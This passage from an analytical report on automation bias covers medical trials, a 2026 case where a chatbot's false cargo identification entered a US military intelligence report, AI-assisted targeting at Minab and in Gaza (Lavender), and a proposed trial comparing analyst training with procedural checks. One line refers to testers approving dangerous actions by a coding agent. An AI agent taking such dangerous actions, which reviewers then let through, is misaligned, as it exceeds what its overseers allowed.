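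Wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had ten hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 40 points instead of 28. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 28-point difference combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the help that the other doctors got from correct ones.

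Years of practice in the subject itself may protect people better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
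|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Experience gave only partial protection, though, because even the most experienced did far worse than when the suggestion was right. The groups were small, and radiologists who stay in the job for decades may differ from those who leave.

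An agency could easily overlook this benefit of experience. If the AI were right 95% of the time, these figures imply that the most experienced group would score 80.5% overall and the least experienced 76.7%. A manager seeing a gap of under 4 points might decide that senior staff were not worth their higher salaries, even though they would catch many more of the AI's mistakes. Senior radiologists also learned to read mammograms without AI, and if the loss of skill seen in colonoscopy is common, their successors may not reach the same level.

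Experience probably helps most when people find out whether they were right, as radiologists often do. Intelligence analysts are more like bail judges, who often don't find out. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges who overrode the algorithm well had about as many years of experience as those who did so badly.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and an intelligence report containing the claim circulated across the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

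ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) sets out the steps CNN described. The right-hand column lists checks that could have exposed the error earlier.

| What happened | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|
| An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo | Have someone who knows the materials compare the answer with the manifest |
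| The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report | Mark the identification as a chatbot's output |
| The analyst circulated the report | Have a second analyst open the sources before release |
| Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off | Confirm the central claim before the aircraft leave |
| Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found the error | |

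The most important missing decision point was between the chatbot's answer and the finished report. At that stage the claim was still only on one analyst's screen, and a materials specialist might have been able to check it in a few minutes. Once it was written up in the standard format, it looked like every other report that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

That format also kept readers from using any training they had in automation bias. Officials apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had helped produce the report. Until then, only the analyst could have been wary of the AI, because the officials thought they were relying on a colleague and had no reason to look for the mistakes a chatbot makes.

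The review that caught the error came just before an action that would have been very hard to undo. Supporters of decision points could fairly claim it as a success, since they recommend a gate before an irreversible step. Sceptics could reply that everyone else who read the report had already let it through. Who is right depends partly on why officials looked again, which CNN's account doesn't explain. The procedure worked if a routine check before boardings caught the error, but the military was lucky if one person on duty happened to find the claim odd.

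Press accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. But CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that such an analyst wrote the false report and that officials "dug deeper into the report", which means other people caught the mistake.

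CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its account also doesn't make clear whether the analyst had any training in using AI, whether a supervisor approved the report, or how many other chatbot-assisted reports were circulating at the time. That number matters because one false report in ten would be alarming, while one in 10,000 might compare well with the error rate of human analysts.

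The number of such reports is likely to grow. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to give three million personnel access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. An analyst who learns the limits of one chatbot may therefore soon be using another.

### The school in Minab

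On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children among the dead. US forces were choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, says the system ran Anthropic's Claude.

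The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school, so public accounts rely on officials who spoke to journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reports that investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The military had classed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

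Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, these staff thought the software was checking how old the data was, the company thought the military was checking, and perhaps nobody checked.

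Others blame people. In March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

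These accounts are compatible. People left the database out of date, the software may have suggested a target from it, and a person may then have approved the strike. That approval would establish who was formally responsible, but not whether anyone had looked at a recent picture. Air Force Times reports that people seeking answers have asked whether a human verified the target's accuracy and were still waiting for an official explanation.

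The pace of the campaign makes it hard to assume that targets were checked thoroughly. Air Force Times cites a *Washington Post* report that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier case in which twenty people using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people working around the clock could spend a combined 48 hours on each target, and twenty could spend 29 minutes. Central Command's actual staffing is not public, and planners had probably prepared many targets in advance, so the actual time per target could be much higher. Still, replacing most of the people who handled a target also removes most of the chances for someone to notice a detail such as a football pitch.

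An expert had spotted the change at Minab seven years earlier, so the failure was not mainly one of expertise. It looks more like an error of omission at Central Command. Maven gave no warning, and some staff seem to have taken this to mean that the information was current.

### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with errors in about 10% of cases. They said an officer might spend only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

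The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. Outsiders can't check either version against the military's records.

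Better training for individual officers would have made little difference on either account. If officers had only 20 seconds, even an excellent analyst could not have examined the evidence. If commanders set the required level of confidence, an officer who followed it was obeying a policy, which Kahn and colleagues rightly distinguish from automation bias. If commanders accept any identification with a probability of at least 80%, about one in five of the people just above that threshold will be the wrong person, however carefully officers apply the rule.

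### What training can do and what procedure can do

A rule can require a satellite image from the past year, but somebody still has to recognise that painted walls and a pitch probably mean a school. In the ship case, a procedure could have sent the chatbot's answer to a second person, but that person would have needed to know enough about the materials to see that it was wrong. Without that knowledge, the check would have added little more than a signature, as happened with most of the testers who approved dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent.

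Experts are also needed where no rule could give the answer. Summers describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that depends on its help. No checklist could cover all such effects, so the policy adviser has to rely on experience.

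Training about AI seems most useful when it is specific. Staff at Central Command needed to know that Maven might not warn them about old data, rather than take a course on how neural networks learn. An instructor could have explained this in a few minutes. General warnings are less promising, given that the doctors in Qazi's trial had practised evaluating a language model's output and still did much worse when that output was faulty.

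Procedure can protect people who don't know that anything is wrong. A label reading "cargo identified by chatbot, not checked against the manifest" would have alerted every reader of the ship report, trained or not. If the two American databases had been connected, the 2019 note would have reached whoever reviewed the target. Training could not have done this, because even a brilliant analyst can't consider a document they never see. This matters particularly for errors of omission, which training did not reduce in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

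Only the organisation can provide time and staff. Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now which judgements must stay human. That would be a sensible start, but the governments would also have to decide how many people will make those judgements and how long each judgement may take. Otherwise, people could be blamed for judgements they lacked the time or staff to make properly.

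### A trial that separates training from procedure

None of this evidence shows how much an agency would gain from training its analysts compared with changing its procedures. A trial could test both at once by assigning analysts at random to four groups:

| | Usual procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | Group A | Group B |
| **Extra training** | Group C | Group D |

The training would cover the errors that the agency's own agent makes and give analysts practice in finding them. Under the new procedure, a report would show which claims came from the agent and how old the evidence was. A second analyst would open the sources for the report's central claim before release. All four groups would do their normal work with the same agent, and the agency would plant visible errors and omissions in some of the agent's drafts.

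If training raises the share of planted errors that analysts catch from 40% to 55%, a trial would need about 173 planted errors each for analysts with the training and analysts without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same errors can also be used to compare the two procedures, so 40 analysts could be enough for both comparisons if each saw about nine errors. If a tenth of the variation in catching errors comes from differences between analysts, the trial would need about 70 analysts.

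Establishing whether training and procedure reinforce each other would take roughly four times as many analysts, assuming that this effect is as large as the effect of training alone. A single agency might not have enough analysts, but several agencies could pool their results if they used similar agents and planted similar errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* partly addresses how training and procedure combine. It reports a trial with 72 doctors, all trained in AI, that tested whether a behavioural nudge, a small prompt to steer people's choices, would reduce automation bias.

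The agency should also record how much correct work each group rejects, and repeat the measurements after six months in case the training wears off. It should recruit both new and senior analysts and compare their results within each group. If senior analysts caught more errors even without training, that would be a reason to keep them reviewing the agent's work. If the new procedure closed the gap between new and senior analysts for visible errors but not for omissions, junior staff could check citations while the most experienced analysts looked for what the agent had missed.
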